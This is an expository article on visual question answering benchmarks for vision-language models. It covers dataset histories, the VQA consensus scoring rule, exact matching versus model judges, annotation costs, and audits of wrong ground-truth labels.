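# Visual question answering benchmarks and their limits as tests of reasoning in vision-language models

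## Visual question answering and the tests built on it

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. A VQA benchmark consists of images, questions, correct answers and a rule for scoring replies. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. Developers cite the scores as evidence that a model can see, read or reason.

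An item consists of an image, a question and a stored answer. *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (Singh, Natarajan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a photograph of some crayons, the question "which brand are the crayons?" and the answer "crayola". A model that works from the picture has to find the text, read it at an angle and decide that this word answers the question. But a person could make a good guess from the question alone.

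Both routes are open to a VLM because of how it produces an answer. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a design in which a visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors. Most current encoders cut the image into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, convert each square into a vector and then adjust each vector based on the others. A fusion mechanism makes these vectors available to a language model along with the question. The language model then writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v) for every possible next token, where t₁ to tᵢ₋₁ are the tokens so far, including the question, and v stands for the image vectors. These probabilities also depend on the wording of the question and on what the language model learned from its training text, so "crayola" may get the highest probability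 almost regardless of v.

A benchmark's ground truth is the stored answer it counts as correct. In many datasets this is whatever a few people typed when they looked at the picture, so it may be wrong. In an open-ended test, the model writes its own answer and a program compares it with the ground truth, so a correct answer may be marked wrong because it is worded differently. In a multiple-choice test, the model picks from a list, which makes marking easy but lets a model succeed some of the time by guessing. The chance level is the score that random guessing would earn, which is 25% with four options. A program can score well above chance without using the picture. One version of the 2015 VQA dataset offered 18 options per question, so random guessing would earn roughly 6%, but a program that always answered "yes" scored 29.66%.

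All of these tests are static, meaning that their makers fix the inputs in advance and nothing the model does changes what it sees next. In an interactive test, the model acts, the environment changes, and the model sees the result before it acts again. For example, an interactive test might have the model navigate a building instead of answering a question about its floor plan.

### Datasets since 2014

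Malinowski and Fritz (2014), of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany, introduced the first major dataset, DAQUAR, in *A Multi-World Approach to Question Answering about Real-World Scenes*. At the time, "understanding" a scene usually meant labelling each region of a picture correctly, and they wanted to test perception, language and deduction together. DAQUAR has 1,449 images of indoor scenes and 12,468 question-answer pairs, which five in-house participants wrote. Questions could take any form, but answers had to be basic colours, numbers, objects from a list of 894 categories, or sets of these, so that a program could mark them. Malinowski and Fritz's own system answered 7.86% of the questions correctly, even with human-made labels for every object in the scene, compared with 4.4% for always giving the most popular answer.

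People scored only 50.2%. Malinowski and Fritz expected near-synonyms to cause trouble, so they also used a softer measure that gives credit to related words according to their positions in a taxonomy. "Carton" for "box" earns 0.94, but "stove" and "fire extinguisher" still score 0.82, so they cut the credit tenfold for anything below a chosen threshold. With the threshold at 0.9, the human score rose to just 50.82%, which suggests that near-synonyms explain little of the disagreement. Other disagreements were harder to correct through scoring. Annotators called the same thing a "night stand", "stool" or "cabinet", and the meaning of "in front of" depends on point of view. Malinowski and Fritz (2014) concluded in *Towards a Visual Turing Challenge* that a benchmark should collect several human answers to each question and measure replies against a "social consensus".

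In *Visual Turing test for computer vision systems*, Geman, Geman and colleagues (2015) objected that existing tests checked only whether a system could detect and locate objects. They built a program that generates a chain of yes/no questions about a photograph. It might ask whether there is a person in a certain region, then whether there is a second person, and then whether the two are talking. A human operator supplies the correct answer to each question or rejects the question as ambiguous. The program chooses each new question so that, given the correct answers so far, yes and no are almost equally likely, so knowing what street scenes usually contain should be of little help.

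In Geman and colleagues' account, the operator's answers determine which questions come next, though Brown University (2015), where some of the team worked, described the test as if the computer's replies did. A system that gets everything wrong can therefore face the same questions as one that gets everything right, so the test is static by the definitions above, even though it resembles a conversation. Stuart Geman hoped it would change what the field worked on, since researchers "tend to 'teach to the test'". According to *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research*, many scientists in the area still see their tasks as stepping stones toward a visual Turing test.

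Most researchers adopted the VQA dataset, which Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) introduced in *VQA* to overcome the small size and restricted answers of earlier datasets. Crowd workers wrote 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs, and other workers answered them in their own words. Much of the later work tried to fix problems with the dataset. Models could do well by exploiting regularities in the wording, so Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, built a balanced second version that pairs nearly every question with two similar images that have different answers. CLEVR, from the same period, used computer-rendered scenes and program-written questions to isolate logical reasoning. GQA (2019) applied program-written questions to photographs by using scene graphs, which are structured records of the objects in a picture and the relations between them.

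Other researchers thought the questions were too easy. Crowd workers had estimated how old a person would need to be to answer each of 10,000 questions in the VQA dataset. From these estimates, Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019) calculated in *OK-VQA* that a child of ten or younger could answer more than 78% of them. OK-VQA keeps only questions that need knowledge from outside the picture. One item pairs a picture of a teddy bear with the question of which American president is associated with it (Teddy Roosevelt). Some earlier datasets also required outside knowledge, but it came from a prepared knowledge base. In FVQA, each question comes with a "supporting fact", such as that a fire hydrant can be used for fighting fires (*A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms*, 2024). In OK-VQA, the model has to work out which fact it needs and where to get it.

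Marino and colleagues built OK-VQA by filtering 86,700 crowd-written questions down to 14,055. They removed questions that needed no outside knowledge, questions on which the annotators did not agree at all, and many whose answers were too common. For example, a model asked for the season could nearly always answer "winter" when there was snow. BAN, a strong model at the time, scored 25.17% on OK-VQA, whereas Singh and colleagues list it at 69.08% on the balanced VQA dataset. The need for outside knowledge probably explains much of that gap, but OK-VQA's smaller training set may also contribute, since it had only 9,009 questions compared with more than 443,000 in the balanced dataset.

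TextVQA, the source of the crayon item, consists of questions that require reading text in an image, which were rare in the standard datasets. Yet in an earlier study, up to 21% of the questions that visually impaired people asked about their surroundings involved reading, for instance the temperature on an oven dial. VizWiz did come from visually impaired users, but it was small, and 58% of its questions were unanswerable. Singh and colleagues therefore had sighted people write 45,336 questions on 28,408 images from categories likely to contain writing, such as billboards and whiteboards. To answer, a model must recognise that the question is about text, find the text, turn pixels into characters, relate the characters to the scene ("on the tail of the plane"), and decide whether to copy the words or infer something from them. The best systems of 2018 struggled with these steps.

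Exam-style benchmarks followed as models improved. MMMU (2024) contains college-level questions from many academic subjects, and MMMU-Pro (2025) is a harder revision designed to prevent models from answering from the text alone. Researchers have since begun checking existing items one by one. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) examined 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks and kept 7,262, including only 15.7% of MMMU's items. They removed items that models could answer from the text, items with faulty answers or scoring, and saturated items, which nearly all current models answer correctly and which therefore no longer distinguish between models.

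### The case for questions over captions

These audits cast doubt on an argument from 2014 and 2015. Agrawal and colleagues wanted an "AI-complete" task, by which they meant roughly one that no narrow trick would solve. They said such a task should require knowledge from more than one subfield of AI and have a well-defined numerical score.

Their evidence for the first condition was the variety of questions people ask. "What kind of cheese is on the pizza?" needs fine-grained recognition, "How many bikes are there?" needs object detection, and "Is this man crying?" needs a judgement about an activity. "Is this a vegetarian pizza?" needs some knowledge of food, and "Does this person have 20/20 vision?" needs the common sense to look for glasses. The second condition was fairly easy to meet because people answer such questions briefly. Of the answers about photographs, 89.32% were a single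 word, so a program could check whether a reply matched what people had written. It gave full credit to any answer given by at least three of the ten people who answered the question.

The obvious alternative was captioning, the task of describing an image in a sentence, but Agrawal and colleagues thought a system could write decent captions from a rough impression of the scene and statistics about which words follow which. They also considered the marking of captions an open problem. Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, cite BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation that counts shared word sequences. It once ranked a system's captions above human ones, although only 23.3% of human judges rated them as good or better. A captioning system can also choose its own level of detail, and "A person is walking down a street" is true of a great many photographs. In VQA the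 question sets the level of detail. It can concern the whole scene, as in "What season is this?", or one small part of it, such as the colour of the dog behind the girl in the white dress.

Agrawal and colleagues found that crowd workers who saw only the question gave the accepted answer 40.81% of the time. With a human-written caption instead of the picture, the figure was 57.47%, on a smaller sample, and with the picture itself it was 83.30%. Captions evidently leave out much of what people ask about. Yes/no questions account for much of the question-only score. Without the picture, workers gave the accepted answer to 67.60% of them, but to only 21.22% of questions that called for neither yes/no nor a number. Agrawal and colleagues took these results as proof that the image mattered. It did matter on average, but the results don't show that any particular question needed its image.

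Malinowski and Fritz (2015), in *Hard to Cheat*, also argued that VQA allows fair comparison between very different systems, because a benchmark judges only their answers and imposes no particular internal representation. They thought that short, definite answers left less room for bluffing than conversation does, since a human judge in Turing's original test may read meaning into vague replies. Both points hold up, but the claim that VQA exercises many abilities depends on how a system reaches its answers, which a score based on answers alone does not show.

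### What the user of a benchmark has to ask

Kafle and Kanan wrote early on that if an algorithm could answer arbitrary questions about images as well as people do, much of computer vision would arguably be solved, but only if the benchmarks were good enough to support such a bold claim. Anyone relying on a benchmark score therefore has three questions to answer about the benchmark.

Some benchmark items have wrong answers or other defects, which can make them look hard. Yuan and colleagues found 695 items that none of twelve models answered correctly. Manual checks showed that 27.8% of these had a wrong stored answer, an ambiguous question, or a scoring rule that rejected good replies. POPE's questions ask only whether a given object appears in a picture, but *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) estimates that nearly one in ten has a wrong or ambiguous label.

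A shortcut is any pattern that lets a model answer a visual question correctly without using the image, and the crayon item very likely has one. Opinion on such items has shifted. In 2014, Malinowski and Fritz welcomed questions like "Which object on the table is used for cutting?" because a system with common sense could narrow the answer to a knife or scissors before looking. An auditor in 2026 might well remove that question for the same reason. The problem is large. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran four leading models on six benchmarks without the images, and the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy.

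An item can have a correct answer and need its image, and still test less than its makers intended. *ASTERISM* (2026), an audit of questions that come with several images, removed one item that shows the Marina Bay Sands hotel in one picture and the Merlion statue in another. Either landmark is enough to answer "Singapore", so a model does not need to combine the two. Similarly, a static item ends when the model replies, so a score on such items supports claims about planning, or about recovering from one's own mistakes, only if there is separate reason to think that answering in one go draws on the same ability.

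## Collecting questions and answers from people

Agrawal and colleagues took the photographs for the VQA dataset from MS COCO, a Microsoft collection whose makers had looked for pictures with several objects in a rich setting, because they expected complex scenes to give people more to ask about. They also published 50,000 clip-art scenes, which workers put together with a drag-and-drop tool, so that researchers could study reasoning without first having to recognise things in photographs.

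A question like "What color is the cat?" needs little more than simple recognition, and Agrawal and colleagues also wanted questions that required common sense. In pilot studies, they asked workers to write questions that a toddler, an alien or a "smart robot" would have trouble answering, and they kept the robot version because it produced the most interesting and varied questions. They told workers that the robot could name and locate every object and recognise the type of scene and people's expressions and poses. The workers' task was to "stump this smart robot" with a question that any human could easily answer by looking at the picture. Three workers wrote one question each about every picture. The later ones saw the earlier questions and were told that the robot already knew the answers, which pushed them to ask about something else.

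The instruction only partly worked. Workers had to guess what such a machine would find hard, and some wrote questions like "Is that a bird in the sky?", which a robot could answer just by naming the objects in the image. About 38% of the questions have a yes/no answer, and another 12% have a number. Agrawal and colleagues asked ten people to judge whether each of 10,000 questions needed common sense. At least three of the ten thought so for 47.43% of the questions, but at least six did for only 18.14%.

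### Ten answers and a scoring rule

Ten workers who had not written the question then answered it while looking at the picture. They had to give a brief phrase, leave out their opinions, and say whether they thought their answer was correct. Three more people answered without seeing the picture. Their answers supplied wrong but plausible options for the multiple-choice version and showed how well people could guess. Each question therefore has 13 answers, so the 614,163 questions about photographs have 7,984,119 in all, the total that Agrawal and colleagues report.

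They collected so many because a question may have several good answers. "White", "tan" and "off-white" could all describe the same wall, and people sometimes split between "yes" and "no". The score for a reply depends on how many people gave the same answer:

score = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

The official program is slightly stricter than this formula suggests. It leaves out each of the ten people in turn, applies the formula to the other nine, and averages the ten results. Agrawal and colleagues chose this procedure to score machines and people the same way, since a person's answer can only be compared with those of the nine others.

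If two of the ten people gave the model's answer, the model's average score is 0.6. In eight of the ten rounds, the program leaves out someone else's answer, so both matching answers remain and the score is 2/3. In the other two rounds, it leaves out one of the matching answers, and the score is 1/3.

| People out of ten who gave the answer | Average over the ten rounds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9 × 1/3 + 1 × 0) / 10 | 0.3 |
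| 2 | (8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 | 0.6 |
| 3 | (7 × 1 + 3 × 2/3) / 10 | 0.9 |
| 4 or more | 1 in every round | 1 |

Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018), in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS*, give the example of a picture with the question "How is the veggies being cut?" Four people answered "diced", which earns a score of 1. Two people answered "cubed" and two answered "squares", which each earn 0.6, and one answered "with knife", which earns 0.3.

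The program standardizes the text before comparing it. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, it puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits, removes "a", "an" and "the", and replaces most punctuation with spaces. It keeps colons because they often belong to times such as 2:50. It does not adjust for synonyms or plurals. Agrawal and colleagues considered a looser comparison based on Word2Vec, which represents words as vectors, but rejected it because Word2Vec often groups words that a test needs to distinguish, such as "left" and "right".

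### How far people agree

By this rule, people who saw the picture scored 83.30% overall, with 95.77% on yes/no questions, 83.39% on questions answered with a number and 72.67% on the rest. Much of the disagreement is probably about wording, since "happy" and "joyful" count as different answers. The average question has 2.70 different answers, and people gave different answers even to questions on which all of them felt confident. A model trained without the answers that workers were unsure of scored about one point lower than a model trained on all the answers.

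Agreement was lowest on some of the questions that seem to need the most thought. People scored 95.59% on questions that begin with "what sport" but 43.56% on "where" questions and 21.50% on "why" questions, which workers also rated among the most dependent on common sense. There are many reasonable ways to say why a man is holding an umbrella, and few match word for word. A model's score on "why" questions is therefore a very poor measure of its ability to explain a picture. "Why" questions make up only 1.2% of the dataset, so they hardly affect the overall score.

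A machine can score above 83.30% without seeing any better than people do. A person does well by happening to choose the words that other people chose, but a system trained on the crowd's answers can learn which wording is most common. If it always gave the most common answer, it would outscore the average person. A machine cannot reach 100%, however. Jolly and colleagues point out that if no answer to a question has more than three votes, no reply to it can earn more than 0.9. All ten people gave the same answer to only 35% of the questions in the VQA dataset. The rule can also give full credit to opposite answers, as in a question Jolly and colleagues show where most people answered "no" but enough answered "yes".

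MaSSeS, a proposed replacement for the standard rule, divides the votes for a model's answer by the votes for the most common answer, merges answers with similar meanings, and gives less weight to questions on which people disagree. But its scores depend heavily on how similar two answers must be to merge. On the VQA dataset, one model scored 54.2% under the standard rule, 56.7% under MaSSeS with a tolerant threshold, and 45.8% with a strict one.

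### The eighteen options

The multiple-choice version of the dataset avoids some of these problems by giving the answers a fixed wording. To assemble the 18 options for each question, Agrawal and colleagues started with the most common of the ten answers, which they treated as correct, and added the three answers from people who had not seen the picture. If those three were not all different, they borrowed answers from similar questions. Then they added the ten most popular answers in the dataset, which were "yes", "no", "1", "2", "3", "4", "white", "red", "blue" and "green". Without this step, a program could have inferred that a question was yes/no because "yes" and "no" were on its list. Finally, they filled the remaining places with correct answers to randomly chosen questions and shuffled the list.

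The first three sources supply at most 14 options, so at least four are always random. Many of the 18 are easy to dismiss. For a question about which sport is being played, for example, all ten popular answers make no sense. The chance level of roughly 6% therefore understates how well a program can do by guessing sensibly. The scoring rule matches the open-ended version, so more than one option can earn credit.

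On a random sample of 3,000 questions, people averaged 88.53% with the options and 80.62% without them. The options made almost no difference on yes/no questions, but on questions that called for neither yes/no nor a number, they raised the average from 69.69% to 84.64%. This gain may come partly from the list giving people ideas, but it also suggests that people often agreed about what was in the picture and phrased their answers differently.

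### Questions from people who need the answer

The people who wrote questions for the VQA dataset could see the picture and did not need the answer. Other early datasets were similar. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, compared 14 of them and found that the questions always came from crowd workers, in-house participants or programs. Some teams checked their questions more than others. For Visual7W, three further workers rated each question, and the makers dropped any with fewer than two positive votes (Gupta, 2017, *Survey of Visual Question Answering*). Workers also drew boxes around the objects a question mentioned, to show, for example, which of two red cars it was about.

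VizWiz began as a phone app, released in 2011, that let blind people photograph something, record a spoken question about it and get an answer from a sighted person. The app gathered 72,205 questions in four years, and users agreed to share 48,169 of them anonymously. Crowd workers transcribed the recordings so that nobody could recognise the voices. Gurari and colleagues then removed 7,477 entries with fewer than two words and thousands more that might identify someone or cause offence. Even a menu from a local restaurant could help identify someone, because local libraries keep lists of their blind members. The published dataset has 31,173 questions.

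The most common question is "What is this?" Others ask who a letter is for, what type of pills are in a bottle, or which of two bags would suit a gift. Some recordings start late and capture only fragments, such as "oven set to thanks?" Since the photographers could not check their pictures, many are blurred, dark or aimed at the wrong thing. Gurari and colleagues therefore let the ten workers who answered each question reply "unsuitable image" or "unanswerable", and at least half of them did so for 28.63% of the questions. Singh and colleagues give a much higher figure, 58%, but Gurari and colleagues' count is safer because they made the dataset.

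Three strong systems trained on the balanced VQA dataset scored only about 14% on VizWiz. These systems could answer only from a fixed list, and only 824 of the 3,000 most common answers in VizWiz are also among the 3,000 most common in the balanced dataset. Further training on VizWiz raised the best of them to 47.5%, but more than half of that score came from correctly identifying questions as unanswerable. That system scored 29.4% on the largest group of questions, which are answerable and call for something other than yes, no or a number.

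People scored 75% on VizWiz, well below the highest possible score. Ten people answered each question, and all ten gave the same answer to only 3% of the questions. At least four gave the most common answer to 72.83% of the questions, exactly three did for 15.5%, and exactly two did for 9.67%. Under the scoring rule, a system that always gave the most common answer would therefore score about 93%, 18 points above the human score.

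Questions from blind people still reveal weaknesses in models, even though models have improved a lot. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, and collected 551 diary entries over two weeks. The app's first descriptions of the photographs averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy. But in 68% of the entries, people then asked questions, and 22.2% of the app's replies were wrong, while in another 10.8% it declined to answer. Some errors were hard to notice, such as giving a dose as 200 mg instead of 100 mg. All participants were experienced users of such apps, so beginners might fare differently. VizWiz and the VQA dataset stop after one question, so neither covers the follow-up questions where these errors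 occurred.

### Exact matching and model judges

Exact matching suited the systems of 2015. Agrawal and colleagues' best model chose its reply from the 1,000 most common answers in the dataset, so its output always had the right form. A VLM generates free text, so it may write "The answer is 42" when the stored answer is "42", and exact matching would mark that wrong.

Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, describe a model that was shown a photograph of a jet and asked "What airline is this?" It answered "Air France", but the scoring program marked the reply wrong because the stored answer was "Airfrance". To see how common such cases are, they ran six VLMs on six benchmarks and had a language model judge whether each of more than 37,000 replies rejected by the official scoring meant the same as the stored answer. On ST-VQA, whose questions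 are about text in photographs, the judge accepted between 28% and 48% of the rejected replies from the four models with downloadable weights, which raised their scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. It accepted 21–32% on TextVQA and at most 4% on the part of ChartQA with machine-generated answers, most of which are numbers, dates or yes/no.

People who checked a sample of 570 replies agreed with 97.6% of the judge's acceptances. The correction barely changed the order of the four models, but it made small differences between them hard to interpret, because the average correction on TextVQA was 4.9 points and two neighbouring models were only 0.3 points apart. Better text clean-up would solve only part of the problem. Ye and colleagues wrote rules to repair both the replies and the stored answers, but these recovered just 17.44% of the replies that the judge had accepted. They gave the judge only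 rejected replies, so their corrections could not lower a score.

Exact matching also seems to penalise stronger models more. Among the four models on ST-VQA, the higher the official score, the larger the share of supposed errors that the judge accepted, presumably because a model that makes fewer real mistakes still loses points for its wording. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) reports a similar pattern on VizWiz, where 12 of 20 supposed errors by GPT-4o were valid answers, compared with five and three of 20 for two weaker models. In one case the stored answer was "windows 7 home premium", but GPT-4o had given the title on the screen, "set up windows". Twenty cases per model are too few for a precise estimate.

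Exact matching is a poor way to score longer answers. *VISTAQA* (2026) compared automatic scoring with human marks on 250 free-form replies. Exact matching agreed with the human marks 52% of the time, but it accepted none of the replies that people considered correct. Its kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, was 0. Two language-model judges reached kappas of 0.84 and 0.86.

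Researchers have therefore largely turned to judges for free-form answers. A typical prompt, printed in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), contains the question, the stored answer, the model's reply and the instruction "Judge correctness, not style." Some teams combine judges with exact matching. In *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026), a program accepts any exact match and sends the remaining replies to three different judges, who decide by majority vote.

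Model judges make mistakes, and different judges make different ones. In *Can Vision-Language Models Answer Face to Face Questions in the Real-World?* (2025), people marked 64% of 300 replies correct, while three model judges marked 57%, 59% and 68% of the same replies correct, so the choice of judge alone could move a model's score by 11 points. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which is not specific to VQA, found that judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. But when a reply was close to the reference, some judges erred only by accepting wrong answers and others only by rejecting right ones. Set-ups that differed only in the judge model disagreed on 36.5% of ambiguous items.

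A lenient judge can accept plainly wrong answers. In *Benchmarking and Evaluating VLMs for Software Architecture Diagram Understanding* (2026), a judge and a strict rule agreed on 85.73–95.60% of replies for ten of the eleven models tested. The researchers then collected 3,908 replies that the judge had accepted and the rule had rejected. Most were answers to counting questions, and 23.6% of those were off by more than five. Unless the rule misread the replies, the judge was wrong to accept any of these miscounts. Counting questions have one short answer that a program can check, so using a judge for them adds risk and little benefit.

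Searching for the stored answer anywhere in the reply would handle "The answer is 42", but *MemLens* (2026) warns that this method inflates scores, because a model that reasons at length may mention the right answer and then choose another. The judge model used there agreed with the consensus of three people on 93.6% of 484 items, though it was too lenient on replies of one to three words and had to be corrected for this. A judge that reads only text also cannot check an answer against the picture. Ye and colleagues' text-only judge could recognise "Air France" as another spelling of "Airfrance", but could not check whether "set up windows" was really on the screen.

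Multiple-choice tests need a scoring rule too, because models do not always reply with a letter. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, describe a question from MMAD, an industrial inspection benchmark, that asks whether a part is defective. The model replied "The object is a nail." The scoring program picked the option with the most similar spelling, which was "Yes", and marked the reply correct. They tested five small open models on MMAD, changing only how the program handled replies in which it found no clear choice. When the program marked these replies wrong instead of picking the nearest option, one model's score fell from 74.1% to 52.2% and another's from 65.6% to 44.4%. People who read 110 of these replies found that the model had chosen an option in only 23% of them, yet the nearest-option rule had marked 72% correct. The change did not affect the scores of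 the three models that reliably replied with a letter.

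## What correct answers cost and how often they are wrong

A scoring rule compares a reply with a stored answer, so even a perfect rule can give a wrong score if the stored answer is wrong. For the VQA dataset, ten untrained crowd workers looked at the picture and answered each question. This gives usable answers when anyone who looks at the picture can answer, as with the colour of a wall. It would not work for a chemical structure, because ten people who cannot read one are unlikely to produce the right answer. Hard questions need authors who know the subject, and their time costs more.

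### Expert authors

Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) built *MMMU* by recruiting more than 50 university students, some of them co-authors, to collect problems in their own subjects. The students took problems from textbooks and websites, avoiding sites that prohibit copying, and wrote some themselves. To limit contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, Yue and colleagues advised the students to prefer problems whose answers were in a separate document or at the back of the book.

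The students collected about 13,000 problems, and 11,550 remained after cleaning. A program flagged likely duplicates for the authors to review, co-authors corrected formatting and typing errors, and the team dropped roughly 10% of the problems as too easy. None of these steps requires anyone to solve a problem again, so a wrong answer copied from a textbook could get through. For the human baseline, three college seniors in each of 30 subjects answered 30 questions, with textbooks allowed, and scored between 76.2% and 88.6%. Their 2,700 answers covered only 900 questions, less than 8% of the benchmark.

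Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) put much of the work on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific preprints, into finding good charts. A program preselected 750 figures for each of eight subjects in each of four years. Graduate students looked at these ten at a time and picked one that was a chart and looked different from those already chosen. They went through 24,000 figures to get the 2,323 charts in the final set.

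For each chart, a student then read ten draft questions with answers from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, and chose one, changed one or wrote a new one. The question had to have a single definite answer, such as a label printed on the chart or a number to a stated precision, and could not require specialist knowledge. People still scored 80.5% on these questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the participants or the automatic grader made mistakes.

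By a rough estimate, an item in MMMU costs more than 22 times as much as one in the VQA dataset. Suppose a crowd worker earns $15 an hour, takes a minute to write a question and needs ten seconds for each short answer. A question with ten answers then takes a little under three minutes and costs about 67 cents. Now suppose a student with subject knowledge earns $40 an hour and spends 20 minutes finding and preparing a problem. Allowing for the problems that Yue and colleagues discarded, each item they kept would cost about $15. At these rates, the VQA dataset would still cost more in total, at about $410,000 compared with $173,000 for MMMU, because it has 53 times as many questions. All of the wages and times are assumptions, so only the rough proportions matter.

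Arora and Lee (2019), in *A Free Lunch in Generating Datasets*, tried to get answers for almost nothing by posting computer-written questions under people's Instagram photos. They got replies to 26% of the questions, and to 31% when the question began with something like "wow!" They collected 120,000 replies, but many were full sentences such as "she is wearing her work uniform", where a dataset would store "work uniform". People still had to clean 20% of the replies to make a test set, so some of the cost moved from answering to editing.

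Makers may also have to pay for a benchmark more than once. Wang and colleagues took 174 questions from three older chart benchmarks and wrote new questions about the same charts by hand. The accuracy of one open model, SPHINX V2, fell from 63.2% to 28.7% on the new questions, while the leading commercial models scored about the same on both sets. The open models had trained on the training portions of some of these benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues think the training and test questions were too similar. To delay the need for a replacement, they published the answers for 1,000 of CharXiv's charts and kept the answers for the other 1,323 private. Items can still become too easy when their answers are private. The MMGist audit kept only 15.7% of MMMU's items, so the cost per useful item is more than six times the original cost per item.

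### Labelling the reasoning

A stored answer does not record how to reach it. MMMU has written explanations for 17.62% of its questions, while *Visual Reasoning Tracer* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes the reasoning steps for every question and an outline of each object mentioned in them. One task is to find the player whose jersey number is double that of a teammate on the same side of the net. A model that marks only the right player has given the answer without showing which teammate it used.

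They produced the first drafts automatically. Several programs outlined the objects in each photograph and captioned them, and Google's Gemini model used the captions to write a question, the reasoning and an answer. Five reviewers, all of whom had or were studying for a PhD in computer vision, then checked 1,000 drafts in four steps:

1. They checked the outlines and dropped the draft if any were inaccurate.
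2. They dropped questions that were ambiguous, unnatural or impossible to answer from the image.
3. They checked the reasoning and rewrote it if it was incomplete or relied on irrelevant objects, keeping only the objects needed to justify the answer.
4. They checked the answer and corrected it if necessary.

Only 304 drafts passed review. In one rejected draft, the text identified the right group of skyscrapers, but the answer outline covered two neighbouring buildings. If each review took ten minutes at $40 an hour, the 1,000 reviews would cost about $6,700, or $22 per accepted item. This estimate is too high if reviewers could dismiss bad drafts quickly. Yuan, Sun and colleagues also used the same pipeline to produce 80,000 training examples, which nobody reviewed this way and which they acknowledge are probably noisy too.

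Scoring with the extra labels shows differences between models that scoring only the final answer would miss. When models marked objects with boxes, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, marked 26.6% of the required objects in its reasoning, and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B marked 10.2%. But on the final object, Qwen3-VL-4B had the better overlap with the correct region, 50.6% to 39.0%. A model with a low reasoning score may still have used objects it did not mark. Each question also has only one stored chain of reasoning, so a model that reaches the right answer by another valid route loses credit.

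### How often the ground truth is wrong

Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, audited 33 datasets to build a cleaned collection called DatBench. They ran 27 fairly small models, with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and flagged every item that all of them got wrong. They then used GPT-5.2, a stronger OpenAI model, to check each flagged item for a wrong stored answer, an ambiguous question, or an image too low in resolution. They removed any item with at least one of these defects.

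| Benchmark | Items | All models wrong | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA dataset, balanced version | 214,354 | 2,297 | 1,585 | 0.7% |
| TextVQA | 5,000 | 94 | 56 | 1.1% |
| CharXiv, reasoning questions | 1,000 | 69 | 23 | 2.3% |
| MathVision | 3,040 | 512 | 220 | 7.2% |
| ChartQAPro | 1,948 | 693 | 335 | 17.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 855 | 420 | 24.3% |
| MME-RealWorld, autonomous driving | 5,004 | 2,560 | 2,198 | 43.9% |
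| MME-RealWorld, video monitoring | 2,694 | 1,555 | 1,342 | 49.8% |

Joshi and colleagues' counts for all the datasets add up to 14,514 removed items out of 470,325, or 3.1%. This average is a poor guide to any one benchmark, since two-thirds of the items come from two large datasets, the balanced VQA dataset and OCR-VQA. Joshi and colleagues also report a figure of 42.07% for three spatial reasoning datasets combined. They attribute it mainly to low resolution, but by their own counts the judge called 3,285 of these items ambiguous, 2,639 wrongly labelled and only 1,775 too low in resolution. An item can have several defects.

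Questions written by experts can still have wrong answers. CharXiv and ChartQAPro both contain expert-written questions about charts, yet the judge rejected 2.3% of CharXiv and 17.2% of ChartQAPro. CharXiv requires definite answers that need no specialist knowledge, which may explain part of the gap, because anyone can check such an answer against the chart. CharXiv's low rejection rate also suggests that wrong labels explain only a small part of the 19.5% of its questions that people missed.

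These percentages could be too low. The audit misses a wrongly labelled item if even one of the 27 models gives the same wrong answer as the label, which is quite likely on a yes/no question. It would have missed many of the faulty labels in POPE for the same reason.

These rates could also be too high, especially for difficult benchmarks. All 27 models failed nearly half of MMMU-Pro's items, and many of those items were probably just too hard for models of that size. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the judge might mistake valid specialist reasoning for an error, and they removed doubtful items because they had plenty of others. In the MMGist audit, people found defects in 27.8% of the items that no model had answered correctly, whereas GPT-5.2 found defects in 71% of the flagged items here. The two audits covered different collections, so the gap does not measure the judge's error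 rate, but it is a reason to treat the 24.3% for MMMU-Pro as rough until people have checked it.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a fraction e of the stored answers are wrong. A model answers a fraction a of the sound items correctly, and on the defective items it gives the wrong stored answer a fraction m of the time. Its score is then:

score = a(1 − e) + m × e

A perfect model matches every correct stored answer (a = 1) and no wrong ones (m = 0), so it scores 1 − e, where e is the share of stored answers that are wrong. GPT-5.2 judged 256 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 stored answers (14.8%) to be wrong. If its judgments were all right, a perfect model would score 85.2%, and any model that scored higher must have reproduced some of the wrong answers.

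Even a few per cent of wrong labels can change the order of two close models. Take a test of 1,000 items of which 50 have wrong answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 950 sound items | 855 (90%) | 836 (88%) |
| Gives the wrong stored answer on the 50 defective items | 0 | 20 |
| Score | 85.5% | 85.6% |

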